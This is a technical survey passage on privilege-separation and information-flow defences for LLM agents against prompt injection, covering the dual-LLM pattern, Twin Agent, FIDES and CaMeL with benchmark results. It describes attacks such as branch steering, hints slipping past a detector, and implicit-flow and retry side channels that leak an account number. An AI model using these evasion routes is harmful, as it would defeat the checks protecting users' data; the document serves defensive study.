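Progent's rule-writer has to read untrusted tool results, but an earlier design keeps such text away from the model that has access to tools. In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, Simon Willison (2023) divides an assistant into two language models (LLMs) and an ordinary program called the controller. The privileged model takes the user's request, plans the work and has access to tools, but never sees untrusted content. The quarantined model reads untrusted content and has no tools, and Willison assumes that an attacker could take it over at any moment. The controller runs the tool calls, stores their results and carries text to and from the quarantined model.

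The dual-LLM design is a form of privilege separation, which means dividing a system so that the part reading untrusted content has few powers. The privileged model has to direct work on text it cannot see, so Willison's design passes results by reference. The controller stores each piece of untrusted text under a name, such as VAR1, and gives the privileged model only the name.

### Alice's summary, step by step

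With the split, Alice's first assistant would handle her summary task like this:

1. The controller passes Alice's request to the privileged model.
2. The privileged model calls the account lookup. The number comes from Alice's own records, so the controller can show it to the privileged model.
3. The privileged model asks for the latest email. The controller fetches it, stores the text as VAR1 and reports only that VAR1 is ready.
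4. The privileged model asks for a summary of VAR1. The controller puts the email's text in place of the name and sends the request to the quarantined model.
5. The quarantined model writes a summary. The controller stores it as VAR2 and reports that the summary is finished.
6. The privileged model asks the controller to display VAR2, and Alice reads it.

If the email hijacks the quarantined model, the attacker controls every word of VAR2. But the quarantined model can't fetch the attacker's page and doesn't have the account number. If it writes a tool call into the summary, the controller displays the call as text. The privileged model has both the number and the fetch tool, but none of the attacker's text reaches it. In Dongol's formal model of such agents, an injection likewise cannot add a tool call and can only make an answer wrong.

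In terms of Meta's Rule of Two, the assistant as a whole still has all three risky properties, but neither model has more than two. The quarantined model processes untrusted inputs, while the privileged model can access private data and communicate externally.

The protection weakens if the quarantined model needs private data. Suppose Alice asks whether an invoice in the email matches her bank statement. The controller has to give the quarantined model both texts, and a hijacked model could leak the statement through an image address in its answer. Willison would therefore restrict links and images to approved sites. Even then, the model could encode the statement in a block of text and persuade Alice to paste it into the attacker's website.

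### Six patterns and what they give up

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) includes Willison's design as one of six design patterns. All six follow the principle that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger a consequential action.

| Pattern | How it works | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
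| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | Any request the developer did not foresee |
| Plan-then-execute | The model fixes its tool calls before it reads untrusted content | Choosing the next step from what it finds |
| Map-reduce | A separate model without tools reads each document and returns a restricted value, such as yes or no | Tasks that need the documents' wording |
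| Dual LLM | The privileged model handles untrusted text only by name | Decisions that depend on what the text says |
| Code-then-execute | The privileged model writes a whole program that calls tools and quarantined models | Changing course in ways the program did not provide for |
| Context minimisation | The system removes the user's prompt before the model writes its answer | Answers that respond to details of the prompt |

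Context minimisation, unlike the other five, is meant to defend against the user, who might try to talk a car dealer's chatbot into a large discount.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that general-purpose agents can offer reliable safety guarantees with current language models, and recommend building agents for one application. They expect the dual-LLM pattern to barely reduce an email assistant's usefulness in most uses, because the assistant shouldn't take new instructions from emails anyway.

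The design works less well for other jobs. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an agent that fixes bugs reported by strangers. The privileged model can have a bug report displayed to somebody without reading it, but it can't fix a bug it knows nothing about, and would have to guess what to change in a project with thousands of files.

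### Letting restricted values across

Willison's original design passes results by name, with one exception. If the quarantined model sorts text into a fixed set of categories, the controller can check that the answer is one of them and pass on the answer itself. Jacob and colleagues extend this to whole numbers, decimals, yes-or-no values and choices from a list the developer has vetted. They also limit the length of any series, so an attacker can't encode a message in a long string of numbers.

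One bug-fixing agent receives the type of bug, file numbers and line numbers. A planning model that has never seen the bug report uses these to write three repair plans. A quarantined judge model, which has read the report, picks a plan and returns only its number. A hijacked judge can choose the worst of the three plans, but it can't add one of its own.

A second agent arranges meetings by email, much like Alice's calendar assistant. The quarantined model converts the other person's messages into a list of time slots, and the privileged model compares these with the calendar. In the tested attack, the other person tried to get private event details into a reply. With this design, neither that attack nor the ones on the bug-fixing agent and a shopping agent ever succeeded.

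The safety of short pieces of text is harder to judge. For coding agents, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest converting untrusted documentation into a strict description of a program's functions, with names of at most 30 characters. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, wonders whether even that is safe, since a creative attacker might fit a harmful suggestion into a function's name.

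### The OpenClaw experiment

A looser version of the split passes a whole summary from one model to the other. *Agent Privilege Separation in OpenClaw* (Cheng and Tsao, 2026) describes one built on OpenClaw, an open-source platform for agents with many tools. A reader model sees the emails and can only store a summary. An actor model reads that summary and can send email. In the full version, the summary is a structured message with separate fields for the sender, subject, contents and action items.

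The attacks came from a public contest in which 839 people tried to make an email assistant send a message its user had not authorised (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025, *LLMail-Inject*). Cheng and Tsao collected 22,899 different texts that had worked in the contest's first phase and tried them on a single OpenClaw agent running GPT-5 mini. Only 649 (2.83%) still worked. Cheng and Tsao then ran those against three defended versions.

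| Version | Successful attacks | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 649 | 100% |
| Structured messages alone | 92 | 14.18% |
| Separation alone | 2 | 0.31% |
| Both | 0 | 0% |

Separation clearly accounted for most of the reduction in successful attacks. In the hardest scenario for structured messages, where the attacker wanted a budget figure from another email, 28.3% of attacks succeeded with structured messages alone and none succeeded with separation. It is less clear whether structured messages add anything to separation, because a difference between two successful attacks and none could easily be chance.

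The experiment cannot show how well the split agent resists an attacker who knows about it. The contestants adapted their attacks to several defences, but in every case one model both read the email and sent the message. An attack on the split agent has to make it through the summary and then influence the actor, and nobody wrote these 649 texts to do that. MetaSecAlign also looked strong until Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to it. Cheng and Tsao say they did not test adaptive attacks.

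The starting rate also depends on the setup. When Abdelnabi and colleagues replayed attacks from the contest on GPT-5 mini, 47% succeeded.

Cheng and Tsao also found that, in the full version, 63.7% of the injections left some trace in the summary, which suggests that an adaptive attacker would begin there. A checker recorded suspicious patterns in the summaries but let every summary through. The actor therefore often read content that came from the attack, though it did not act on it.

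Cheng and Tsao say the protection holds however convincing an attack is. This is true of the reader, which has no tool for sending email. But if a hijacked reader can write instructions into a summary, then under the premise an attacker can also hijack the actor, which can send email. Passing the summary by name would remove this weakness, but the actor would no longer know what the emails were about.

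### Twin Agent: short hints

*Twin Agent* (Hu, Jacob and colleagues, July 2026) tries to get more useful information across the split by sending less text. Its Explore Agent reads the untrusted content, and its Safe Agent takes the actions without seeing that content directly. The Explore Agent can also see what the Safe Agent has done so far, and at each step it can send the Safe Agent a hint about what to do next.

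A hint can be short because the two models already share most of the context. The limit was 100 characters in two of the tests and 200 in the third. A language-model detector blocks suspicious hints, and the Safe Agent gets a reminder to treat hints only as information.

| Test and model | Tasks completed, undefended | Tasks completed, Twin Agent | Attack success, undefended | Attack success, Twin Agent |
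|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bug fixing, GPT-5.2 | 61.2% | 62.5% | 97.0% | 0.0% |
| AgentDojo, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 61.9% | 62.9% | 41.5% | 0.1% |
| Customer records and finance, GPT-5.2 | 95.0% | 95.0% | 10.0% | 3.3% |
| Customer records and finance, Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96.7% | 93.3% | 26.7% | 3.3% |

On the bug-fixing test, the split agent completed no tasks when its two models could not communicate, so all of its successes depended on the hints. On AgentDojo, the completion rate in the Slack setting fell from 90.5% to 66.7%, a loss that is not visible in the average.

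Hu and colleagues also ran an adaptive attack on the bug-fixing agent. They used a language model to search for harmful hints that might work on the Safe Agent, then planted text in the bug reports that made the Explore Agent pass those hints on every time. At least one harmful hint got past the detector in 57 tasks, and the Safe Agent carried out the harmful action in 11 of 232 tasks (4.7%).

When Hu and colleagues reran the 11 successful cases five times each, the attack failed every time. They conclude that the successes were largely random. Even random successes are a risk if an attacker can keep trying. At a success rate of 4.7% per task, an attacker who files bug reports with 50 similar projects has about a 91% chance of at least one success, if the outcomes are independent.

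Twin Agent relies on the assumption that short injections rarely work against the best current models. The evidence for this is reasonable, but it concerns how models behave, so the assumption could fail with a new model or a better search for injections. A 100-character hint can carry more than 600 bits, compared with one bit for a yes or no, and the Explore Agent can send a new hint at every step. Hu and colleagues found that longer hints helped the agent complete more tasks but also made attacks more successful. They call the design secure by design but acknowledge that it has no formal guarantee. If an agent's instructions can be hijacked, as this report assumes, the Safe Agent may obey a hint that an attacker wrote, which would let the attacker use its tools.

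### Correct plans with false answers

Strict separation still leaves the attacker in control of the quarantined model's answers. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, accepts this as a flaw in his design and credits Google DeepMind researchers with pointing it out. Their own system, CaMeL, adds checks on where each value came from. In their example of the flaw, a user asks an assistant to send Bob the document he requested at their last meeting, and Bob's address and the document's name are in the meeting notes.

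The privileged model plans to have the quarantined model extract the document's name and the recipient's address from the notes, then to fetch the document and send it. If an attacker has altered the notes, the quarantined model can return the attacker's address, and perhaps the name of a more valuable document. The attacker then receives the document even though the user wanted every step in the plan.

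Drafted replies have the same problem. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that a quarantined model can hide sensitive data in a reply, or include a new injection aimed at the user's colleagues, even if the privileged model refers to the draft only by name. The quarantined model can leak only sensitive data that the controller gave it, so a developer can limit leaks by giving it less.

In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) studied a harder case, an agent that operates a computer by looking at its screen. The privileged model writes a complete plan in advance, with branches for situations such as a cookie notice appearing. A quarantined model looks at the screen and reports which situation applies. The plans averaged about 40 branches, compared with fewer than four for AgentDojo tasks. A false report can send the agent down the wrong branch.

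Foerster and colleagues call this attack branch steering. In one version, an advertisement disguised as a cookie notice led the agent to the attacker's website. The researchers tried checking the screen against the page's underlying code and asking a second model to confirm what the first had seen, but attacks got past both checks. The design also reduced performance. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the split agent retained 57% of the undefended agent's performance with five attempts at each task and 28% with one.

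Sometimes the false answer goes straight to the user. In a system for screening job applicants, a privileged model can write the template for a recommendation, and quarantined models can fill in each candidate's years of experience. A candidate's CV can make the quarantined model that reads it report too many years. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest showing the employer the passage that supports each figure, so that somebody can check it.

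An applicant could also simply lie on the CV, just as a stranger can lie in an email to Alice. With hijacking, the lie appears in the assistant's own words, perhaps without the details that would have made Alice suspicious. If one quarantined model summarises ten emails together, an attacker who wrote one of them can also change what Alice learns from the other nine. The map-reduce pattern prevents this by giving each email to a separate copy of the model, so a malicious email can falsify only its own summary.

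Jacob and colleagues exclude misleading inputs from their threat model, arguing that a false statement does not change the agent's task. Their shopping agent still reduces the damage such inputs can do. It converts each product review to two scores and uses the median across all reviews, so one dishonest reviewer has little influence on a product with many reviews. Taking a median doesn't help with Bob's address, which has only one source.

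### What a developer can claim

For Alice's summary, a developer can claim that no email will make the assistant send her account number to anyone. Only the privileged model can cause a tool call, and it has read only her request and her own records. The argument holds even if every email hijacks the quarantined model.

The trusted base includes the controller, the tools, the program that displays the summary, and the privileged model, which has to plan sensibly from a trusted request. Willison calls his own solution "pretty bad", partly because the extra complexity makes mistakes in the controller likely. An error message that quoted an email's subject line to the privileged model would give an attacker a way to inject instructions. Alice would create the same risk if she pasted part of a stranger's email into her request, because the privileged model treats everything in her request as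 hers.

For Bob's document, the design supports only the claim that the assistant will look in the notes, fetch one document and send it to one address. To claim that Bob will receive the document he asked for, we would also need evidence of where the document's name and the address came from, which a controller that stores values only under names like VAR1 does not record.

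## Labelling data by trust: FIDES

To claim that Bob will receive the right document, a developer needs a system that records where each value came from and keeps that record attached as the value moves between steps. Information-flow control does this. As Microsoft's *Information-flow control* describes it, the system labels each piece of data when it arrives, gives anything derived from that data the combined labels of its sources, and checks the labels before each tool call.

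Each piece of data carries two labels. The integrity label records whether untrusted content could have influenced the data, and is either trusted (T) or untrusted (U). The confidentiality label records who may read it. This can be as simple as public or secret, but a list of permitted readers is more useful. Combined data takes the more restrictive of each label, so it is untrusted if any source is untrusted, and only people who could read every source may read it. In symbols, with ⊔ for "combined with":

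T ⊔ U = U, and R₁ ⊔ R₂ = R₁ ∩ R₂ for two lists of readers.

In Microsoft's example, Alex asks an agent to answer his emails. Priya has sent him a preview of the quarterly sales, and Marco, who isn't allowed to see the figures yet, has also written to him. Once the agent has read both emails, the only people allowed to read anything it writes are {Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}, so it can't send Marco a reply without asking Alex. If Priya had copied Marco on her email, the allowed readers would be {Alex, Marco} and the agent could send him the reply.

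### Biba's two rules

The integrity half goes back to a model that Biba published in 1977. Let I(s) be the integrity level of a program s, and I(o) the level of a piece of data or a resource o, where a higher level means more trusted. Biba's rules are:

- **No reading down:** s may read o only if I(o) ≥ I(s).
- **No writing up:** s may change o only if I(s) ≥ I(o).

Under the strict first rule, a trusted assistant could never open a stranger's email. Narisetty and colleagues therefore apply a softer version to agents, in which s may read anything, but its level then drops to min(I(s), I(o)). After the assistant reads the email, its level is low, and the second rule stops it from making a payment. Both rules are necessary, because lowering the level doesn't block anything by itself, and the second rule would allow the payment if the level had stayed high. This version is close to David C's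 advice to drop a model's privileges to those of whoever wrote the text it reads.

### How FIDES works

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, an agent design from Microsoft that enforces these labels. FIDES keeps a context label for the planner, the model that chooses the tool calls. This label combines the labels of every message the planner has read. Every output gets the whole context label, because nobody can say precisely which messages influenced it.

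When the planner proposes a tool call, ordinary code compares the call's labels with the tool's policy before running it. Two policies cover most cases:

- **Trusted action:** the call may run only if no untrusted content could have influenced the decision to make it. A policy can demand the same of particular arguments, such as a recipient.
- **Permitted flow:** a call that sends data may run only if every recipient is already allowed to read that data.

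*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) applies the first policy to consequential actions and lets tools that send data satisfy either policy. Alice can then share something private on purpose, because a planner that has read nothing untrusted is presumably doing what she asked. Permitted flow alone would not prevent hijacking, but it would stop a hijacked planner from sending data to anyone who couldn't already read it.

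Like the dual-LLM pattern, FIDES hides text behind variable names, but it stores a tool result in a variable only if showing the result would make the context label more restrictive. It can treat each field separately, so the planner might receive an email's date but not its body. To find out more, the planner can inspect the variable, which reveals the text and adds the text's labels to the context. Alternatively, it can query a quarantined model that has no tools and restrict the answer to, for example, yes or no. FIDES can record the type of answer in the label, so a policy may accept an untrusted yes or no where it would reject untrusted text.

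### Alice's tasks with labels

The table shows the context label after each step of Alice's summary task. In the last column, FIDES hides untrusted results, as it did in Costa and colleagues' tests.

| Step | Label of the new data | Context, nothing hidden | Context, untrusted text hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice asks for a summary | T, anyone | T, anyone | T, anyone |
| The assistant looks up her account number | T, {Alice} | T, {Alice} | T, {Alice} |
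| It fetches the email | U, {Alice, sender} | U, {Alice} | T, {Alice} |
| A model writes the summary | U, {Alice} | U, {Alice} | T, {Alice} |

Suppose nothing is hidden from the planner and the email hijacks it, so that it tries to fetch a URL containing the account number. The decision came from an untrusted context, so the call fails the trusted-action policy. The attacker's server is not among the permitted readers, so the call also fails the permitted-flow policy. The summary can still go to Alice, even though it may be false.

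Hiding the email protects the planner, as in the dual-LLM design, and also helps with later requests. If Alice next asks for her bank's opening hours, the planner's context is still trusted, so it can fetch the bank's page. In the other column, the same harmless request fails both policies.

For the calendar assistant, the planner receives only a yes or no answer on whether the email is a meeting request, and an attacker can still falsify that answer. Costa and colleagues note that mail servers can authenticate a sender's address, so the reply's recipient can be labelled trusted even though the email's body is not. This supports the weaker claim made earlier, that the assistant sends only the calendar, and only to the person who wrote the email.

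Protecting Bob's document requires the stricter form of the trusted-action policy. If other people can edit the meeting notes, the address the agent takes from the notes is labelled untrusted, and a policy that only allows trusted recipients blocks the email. The policies in Costa and colleagues' benchmark tests did not check arguments, so an agent configured that way could still send the document to an address the attacker had put in the notes.

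### The guarantee and the benchmark

Costa and colleagues show that FIDES can enforce a property called explicit secrecy. Take two versions of the stored data, d₁ and d₂, that have the same public values but different secrets. Let g be the combined effect of the tool calls in a run. Then g(d₁) and g(d₂) must also have the same public values:

d₁ =ᴸ d₂ implies g(d₁) =ᴸ g(d₂),

where =ᴸ means "has the same public values as". Secrets therefore can't be copied into public places, although an observer may still learn something from which calls the agent makes.

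As in the dual-LLM design, the argument relies on the planner behaving sensibly before it reads any untrusted text. Kolluri and colleagues list the planner among the trusted parts, along with the user and the tools.

On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent and 21 against FIDES with its policy checks turned off. With the checks on, three attacks counted as successes under AgentDojo's own scoring, but Costa and colleagues inspected them and rejected all three, which left zero. One reason they gave for rejecting such cases was that the policy allowed the action, such as sending a Slack message without a link. Zero therefore means that no attack broke the policy, and an attacker might still gain something from actions the policy permits.

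The checks also stopped every attack when the agent hid no data. Hiding data mainly helps the agent complete more tasks, as the completion rates without an attacker show.

| | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Labels and checks, nothing hidden | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES with checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

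The average completion rate across the four settings fell from 84% to 50%, though Costa and colleagues call the loss modest. Part of the drop came from GPT-4o confusing variable names or making unnecessary calls. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks, up from 41% with GPT-4o. Other tasks failed because the policy is designed to block them. Many banking tasks, for example, tell the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the policy forbids. In banking and Slack, more than 40% of the tasks depend on what the agent reads, so a better model can recover only some of the loss.

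### Label creep

Within a session, combining labels can only make them more restrictive. This causes label creep, where one untrusted item taints everything that follows and the system blocks more and more useful actions. If one in ten of the items an agent reads is untrusted and nothing is hidden, the chance that its context is still trusted after 20 items is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. *APPA* (2026) describes an agent with a tainted context as permanently stranded unless the system gives it a defined way to recover.

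Dividing the work among several agents helps somewhat, because each has its own context. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated this in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, using random tasks and different arrangements of agents but no language model. They measured the share of tool calls that introduced a sensitive label or ran under one. In the ideal arrangement, agents that need each other's results communicate directly. With five agents, 20 calls and four sensitive tools, passing everything through a central agent raised the share by about five percentage points over this ideal, and connecting the agents in a ring raised it by about three.

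Adding agents and confining sensitive tools to a few of them also reduced the spread. But if every agent can talk to every other, going from five agents to 20 raises the number of links to monitor from 10 to 190. Even the ideal arrangement left many calls under a sensitive label, so Gregory and colleagues conclude that systems also need a way to relax labels.

One way to reduce label creep is to estimate which inputs influenced a call and drop the labels of the rest. *Sightline* (2026) removed 50.0% of the label creep in one test with a small model, at a miss rate of 3.9% of episodes. An integrity policy that used its estimates blocked all 34 attack calls, but with so few attacks, the true rate of attacks getting through could be as high as 8% (at 95% confidence). The estimator also becomes part of the trusted base, so an attacker who can fool it can remove the label that would have stopped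 the attack.

### Endorsement

Endorsement means that a party the system trusts deliberately raises an integrity label. If Alice reads an email and vouches for it, the system relabels it from U to T, and the planner can then read the email without tainting its context. Relaxing a confidentiality label is called declassification.

Kolluri and colleagues added endorsement to FIDES in an agent called Prudentia. If an email contains a to-do list with ten items, each needing a consequential call, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving all ten calls. Prudentia also tells the planner what the labels and policies are, so it can avoid opening a variable when that would block a later step. On AgentDojo, Prudentia completed up to 9% more tasks than FIDES without human help, and needed up to 1.9 times fewer interventions overall.

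Kolluri and colleagues argue that earlier comparisons were unfair to systems like FIDES because they made the defended agent work entirely alone and compared it with an undefended agent that in practice would ask a person before each consequential action. This is a good point about products that do ask. But Kolluri and colleagues included no attacks in their own tests and assumed that the person would approve every request, so the results measure how often the agent asks, not whether people answer well. Wrongly endorsing an email also does more harm than wrongly approving a call, because it gives the email's author control of the planner in a trusted context instead of permitting one bad action. Prudentia leaves out blanket declassification because whether to reveal something private depends too much on the situation.

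Costa and colleagues also suggest that a system might upgrade a document from U to T after an injection classifier clears it, though they warn against diluting the guarantee this way. Under the premise, the upgrade would remove the guarantee, because the protection would be only as good as the classifier, and Nasr and colleagues got past every classifier they tried.

### Labels that outlast a session

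An agent that saves data to memory has to save the data's trust labels too. Girrens and Wang (2026), in *SPA*, give the example of a user who asks an agent to save the details of an invoice on Monday and to pay the invoice on Tuesday. If the invoice contains an attacker's account number and the saved copy has lost its untrusted label, the checks on Tuesday cannot detect that the account number is untrusted.

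Their system, SPA, plans each request in full before running any tool, and saves results with their labels attached. Later planners see only a description of what was saved. Girrens and Wang extended AgentDojo with tasks that run over several requests, and measured an attack success rate of 0.2% on these tasks and zero on the original benchmark. Turning on the label checks reduced the completion rate from 53.0% to 29.0% on the original tasks and from 62.5% to 35.3% on the extended ones, mainly because the checks rejected plans that passed untrusted results to consequential tools. The agent still retrieved the saved item it needed in 89.9% of cases, so memory was not the difficulty.

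*MemLineage* (2026) also attaches labels to memory entries and could run underneath FIDES. It adds cryptographic protection because an attacker who can write to the memory could otherwise change the labels.

*Ghost in the Agent* (2026), which introduces a competing tracker, suggests that FIDES needs such help. In the paper's tests, FIDES appears to have caught only 5 of 30 flows that crossed between sessions or agents, and to have raised false alarms in 94 of 140 cases where nothing harmful had spread.

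### FlowSeal's criticism

Shim, Karim and colleagues (2026) make a more basic objection in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*. They write that the language model performs all of FIDES's policy enforcement, and that FIDES is therefore vulnerable to their attacks, which mislead an agent about what it is being asked to do. The first claim is wrong, because in Costa and colleagues' published algorithm the program around the planner checks each call and stops if the check fails. Shim and colleagues did not test FIDES.

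Shim and colleagues also consider a different attacker from the one in FIDES, which assumes that the people giving the agent its requests are trustworthy and that the attacker works through tool results. They explicitly exclude prompt injection. In one of their scenarios, an agent holds a man's medical diagnosis, and his ex-wife asks the agent to help fill in a shared page. The agent has not been hijacked, but it treats this as ordinary joint work and writes the diagnosis on the page.

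Whether FIDES would stop this attack depends on how the developer labels the ex-wife's message. If the message is labelled untrusted and the diagnosis has a correct list of readers, writing to the shared page violates both policies. If the developer labels her message trusted because she is talking to the agent directly, the write passes the trusted-action policy and the diagnosis leaks.

Shim and colleagues' own defence, FlowSeal, also uses ordinary code to check calls, and it leaked between 0% and 3.3% of the sensitive items in their tests. But a separate language model decides whether outgoing text reveals a protected record, and FlowSeal's proof does not cover that model's mistakes. If the agent is hijacked, it writes the text this model reads, so FlowSeal's guarantee is then weaker than that of FIDES.

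### When the first label is wrong

None of these systems can check whether incoming data was labelled correctly. Narisetty and colleagues call the assignment of labels the trusted base of the approach, and found it under-specified in every system they surveyed.

The simplest error comes from the user, for example when Alice pastes part of a stranger's email into her request. FIDES labels user messages as trusted and public by default, so every consequential call that follows passes the trusted-action policy. If tools that send data need to satisfy only one of the two policies, the agent can also send out the account number. Requiring both would prevent that leak, but Alice could then no longer choose to send private data to somebody new. An interface could label pasted text as untrusted, but this would cause more label creep when she pastes her own notes.

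Developers can make the same error when they connect tools. Microsoft released FIDES as an experimental feature of its Agent Framework in May 2026. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) explains that an unlabelled tool counts as trusted and public, the most permissive setting for both labels. It also asks developers whether untrusted would be a better default. Untrusted would be safer, because a forgotten label would then block a task instead of letting an attack through.

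Even deliberate labels can be too coarse. The labels Microsoft and GitHub added to GitHub's tool server mark everything from a private code repository as trusted. That is reasonable for code the team wrote, but the same label would apply to a customer's bug report that an employee had copied into the repository.

The benchmark results provide little evidence about such errors. Costa and colleagues marked a field in AgentDojo's data as untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it, so every attack in the test had the correct label. A company has no such list of where attacks will appear, and has to decide for each tool what to trust. Microsoft says that connecting a new server to its experimental gateway requires a description of each tool's output, a function that assigns the labels and a policy. A reviewer can find and fix a mistake in the labelling function like any other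 bug, but until then an attacker can use it against every customer who has that tool.

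## Fixing the plan before reading: CaMeL

In FIDES, the planner chooses each tool call after seeing what the last one returned, so untrusted text can reach the planner partway through a task. CaMeL, published in 2025 by researchers at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich, has the model write its whole plan as a short program before the agent reads any untrusted text. It builds on the dual-LLM design and, like FIDES, records where each value came from, so it can also protect Bob's document.

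### From request to program

In Willison's account, CaMeL handles a request in five steps:

1. The privileged model reads the user's request and writes a program in a restricted form of Python. It never sees what the tools return.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program and makes the tool calls.
3. When the program needs something from untrusted text, a quarantined model without tools extracts it and returns a value of a fixed type, such as an email address.
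4. The interpreter attaches capabilities to every value and keeps track of which values it computed from which others.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks a policy for that tool against the capabilities of the arguments.

*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes two kinds of capability, one listing a value's sources and the other listing the people who may read it. CaMeL's capabilities are tags that limit what a program may do with a piece of data, unlike Hardy's, which gave a program access to a file. Each policy is a small Python function that allows or denies a tool call and gives a reason.

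For Alice's calendar assistant, the privileged model might write something like this:

```python
email = get_latest_email()
wants_meeting = ask_quarantined_model(
    "Does this email ask for a meeting?", email, answer_type=bool)
if wants_meeting:
    calendar = get_calendar()
    send_email(recipient=email.sender, attachment=calendar)
```

As in FIDES, an attacker who falsifies the yes-or-no answer can trigger a reply but can't change its contents. CaMeL checks the policy at the last line. The recipient's address came from the email, and Alice is the calendar's only permitted reader, so a policy that allows only trusted recipients would block the call, and CaMeL could then ask Alice to approve it. If she wants the assistant to reply without her approval, somebody has to write a policy that accepts an authenticated sender when the only attachment is her calendar.

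The privileged model has to write code that handles tool results it has never seen, so it needs a description of each tool's output format in advance. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) had to add these descriptions to their benchmarks in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, as CaMeL's designers did to theirs. Separating the two models also helps with privacy, because the quarantined model can be a small one on Alice's own computer, and then the company that runs the privileged model never sees her emails.

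### The guarantee with and without policies

Peters-Gill and colleagues define CaMeL's guarantee in two parts. The first, control-flow integrity, means that the agent makes only the tool calls its program provides for, and that the program depends only on the user's request and other trusted information. Untrusted data can influence which of the program's branches runs, but cannot add a new one. The second is that the interpreter enforces a set of policies, S, on every tool call. If S is empty, only control-flow integrity remains.

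Control-flow integrity is enough for Alice's summary, because none of the program's calls sends anything to the attacker. Bob's document also needs a policy on the recipient's address.

*The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) similarly divides the 144 pairs of task and attack in AgentDojo's banking setting. In 97 pairs, the attack needed a tool call or file read that would never appear in a program for the user's task. In the other 47, the program's own calls could be enough to carry out the attack. So if the quarantined model always obeys the attacker, a fixed plan without policies stops about two thirds of these attacks and may allow the rest.

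A fixed plan can give less protection when the request is vague. One banking task asks the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. In two of Garby and colleagues' runs without policies, the privileged model wrote a program with a branch for every tool, and the file's contents determined which tools ran. The attacker controlled the file and could therefore choose the tool calls, although every call was already in the program. With policies on, CaMeL blocked every attack in the runs that finished.

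This is an extreme case of branch steering, which Foerster and colleagues demonstrated on computer-use agents. A program that branches on ten independent yes-or-no questions about untrusted text can have up to 2¹⁰ = 1,024 paths, and an attacker who hijacks the quarantined model can choose any of them. Control-flow integrity does not limit how harmful the worst path is.

The second part of the guarantee depends on the policies. In the banking setting, for example, a policy lets the agent change the user's password only if the new password came from the user. Nikolaou and colleagues count 28 such policies for the AgentDojo tools that change something. A company with different tools has to write its own policies and keep them up to date, which CaMeL's designers list among the system's main limitations. Willison, who welcomed CaMeL as the first credible defence that doesn't just add more AI,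 is nervous about any design that requires users to think about security policies.

No policy covers a false summary. CaMeL's designers explicitly exclude attacks whose only effect is misleading text, as Narisetty and colleagues point out.

### Dependencies the interpreter misses

The policies also rely on the interpreter to track sources correctly. CaMeL has no proof that it does, and its designers called a formal treatment a "crucial direction" for further work. Garby and colleagues found cases where the interpreter tracks sources incorrectly.

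In the simplest case, the program builds text from a template. If it inserts an untrusted value into a fixed string, the interpreter treats the result as trusted, so a policy that requires a trusted argument would accept text that an attacker had partly written.

A subtler error involves implicit flows, in which information passes through the choice of branch without being copied. Suppose a program sets a variable called "approved" to true, changes it to false if the quarantined model reports a problem with an invoice, and pays the invoice if the variable is still true. When the model reports a problem, the interpreter marks the new value as untrusted because an untrusted answer caused the change. When the model reports none, the line that changes the variable never runs, so the variable keeps its original value and trusted label, even though that value still depends on the model's answer.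 An attacker who hijacks the model can make it report no problem, and the decision to pay will look as if nothing untrusted had influenced it.

Computer scientists described this weakness in the 1970s, and it affects any system that updates labels only on the branch that runs. An attacker can benefit from it without writing the program, because a privileged model that hasn't been hijacked could easily write the invoice program. Both errors are ordinary bugs that a developer can fix. Until they are fixed, the guarantee for a given policy is weaker than the policy's text suggests.

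### Retries and side channels

A side channel leaks information through a system's behaviour, such as its timing, rather than through any output that the system checks. For example, if a program requests a public web page once for every unread email, the page's owner can count the unread emails, although no request contains private data. According to Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL's designers demonstrated two working side channels in their own system, one using an indirect dependency like those above and the other using errors that an attacker can trigger. The designers also discussed a timing channel, which their implementation mitigates, and concluded that CaMeL is vulnerable to side-channel attacks.

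Garby and colleagues found another leak in the way CaMeL recovers from errors. When a program fails, the privileged model gets an error message and writes a new program. The interpreter tracks labels within each attempt, but the loop that starts the next attempt is ordinary Python outside the interpreter, so labels from earlier attempts are lost. Whether a policy blocks an attempt can depend on secret data, so each attempt can reveal one bit of that data, and the loop can run many times. An eight-digit account number has 10⁸ possible values, and if each attempt halves the possibilities, 27 attempts are enough to identify it.

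CaMeL censors error messages to limit this leak, without a formal guarantee. An attacker would still need to influence what the programs test and to observe the outcomes, so the leak is harder to exploit than a single bad web request. But it lets the privileged model's later programs depend on untrusted data, which the design is supposed to prevent.

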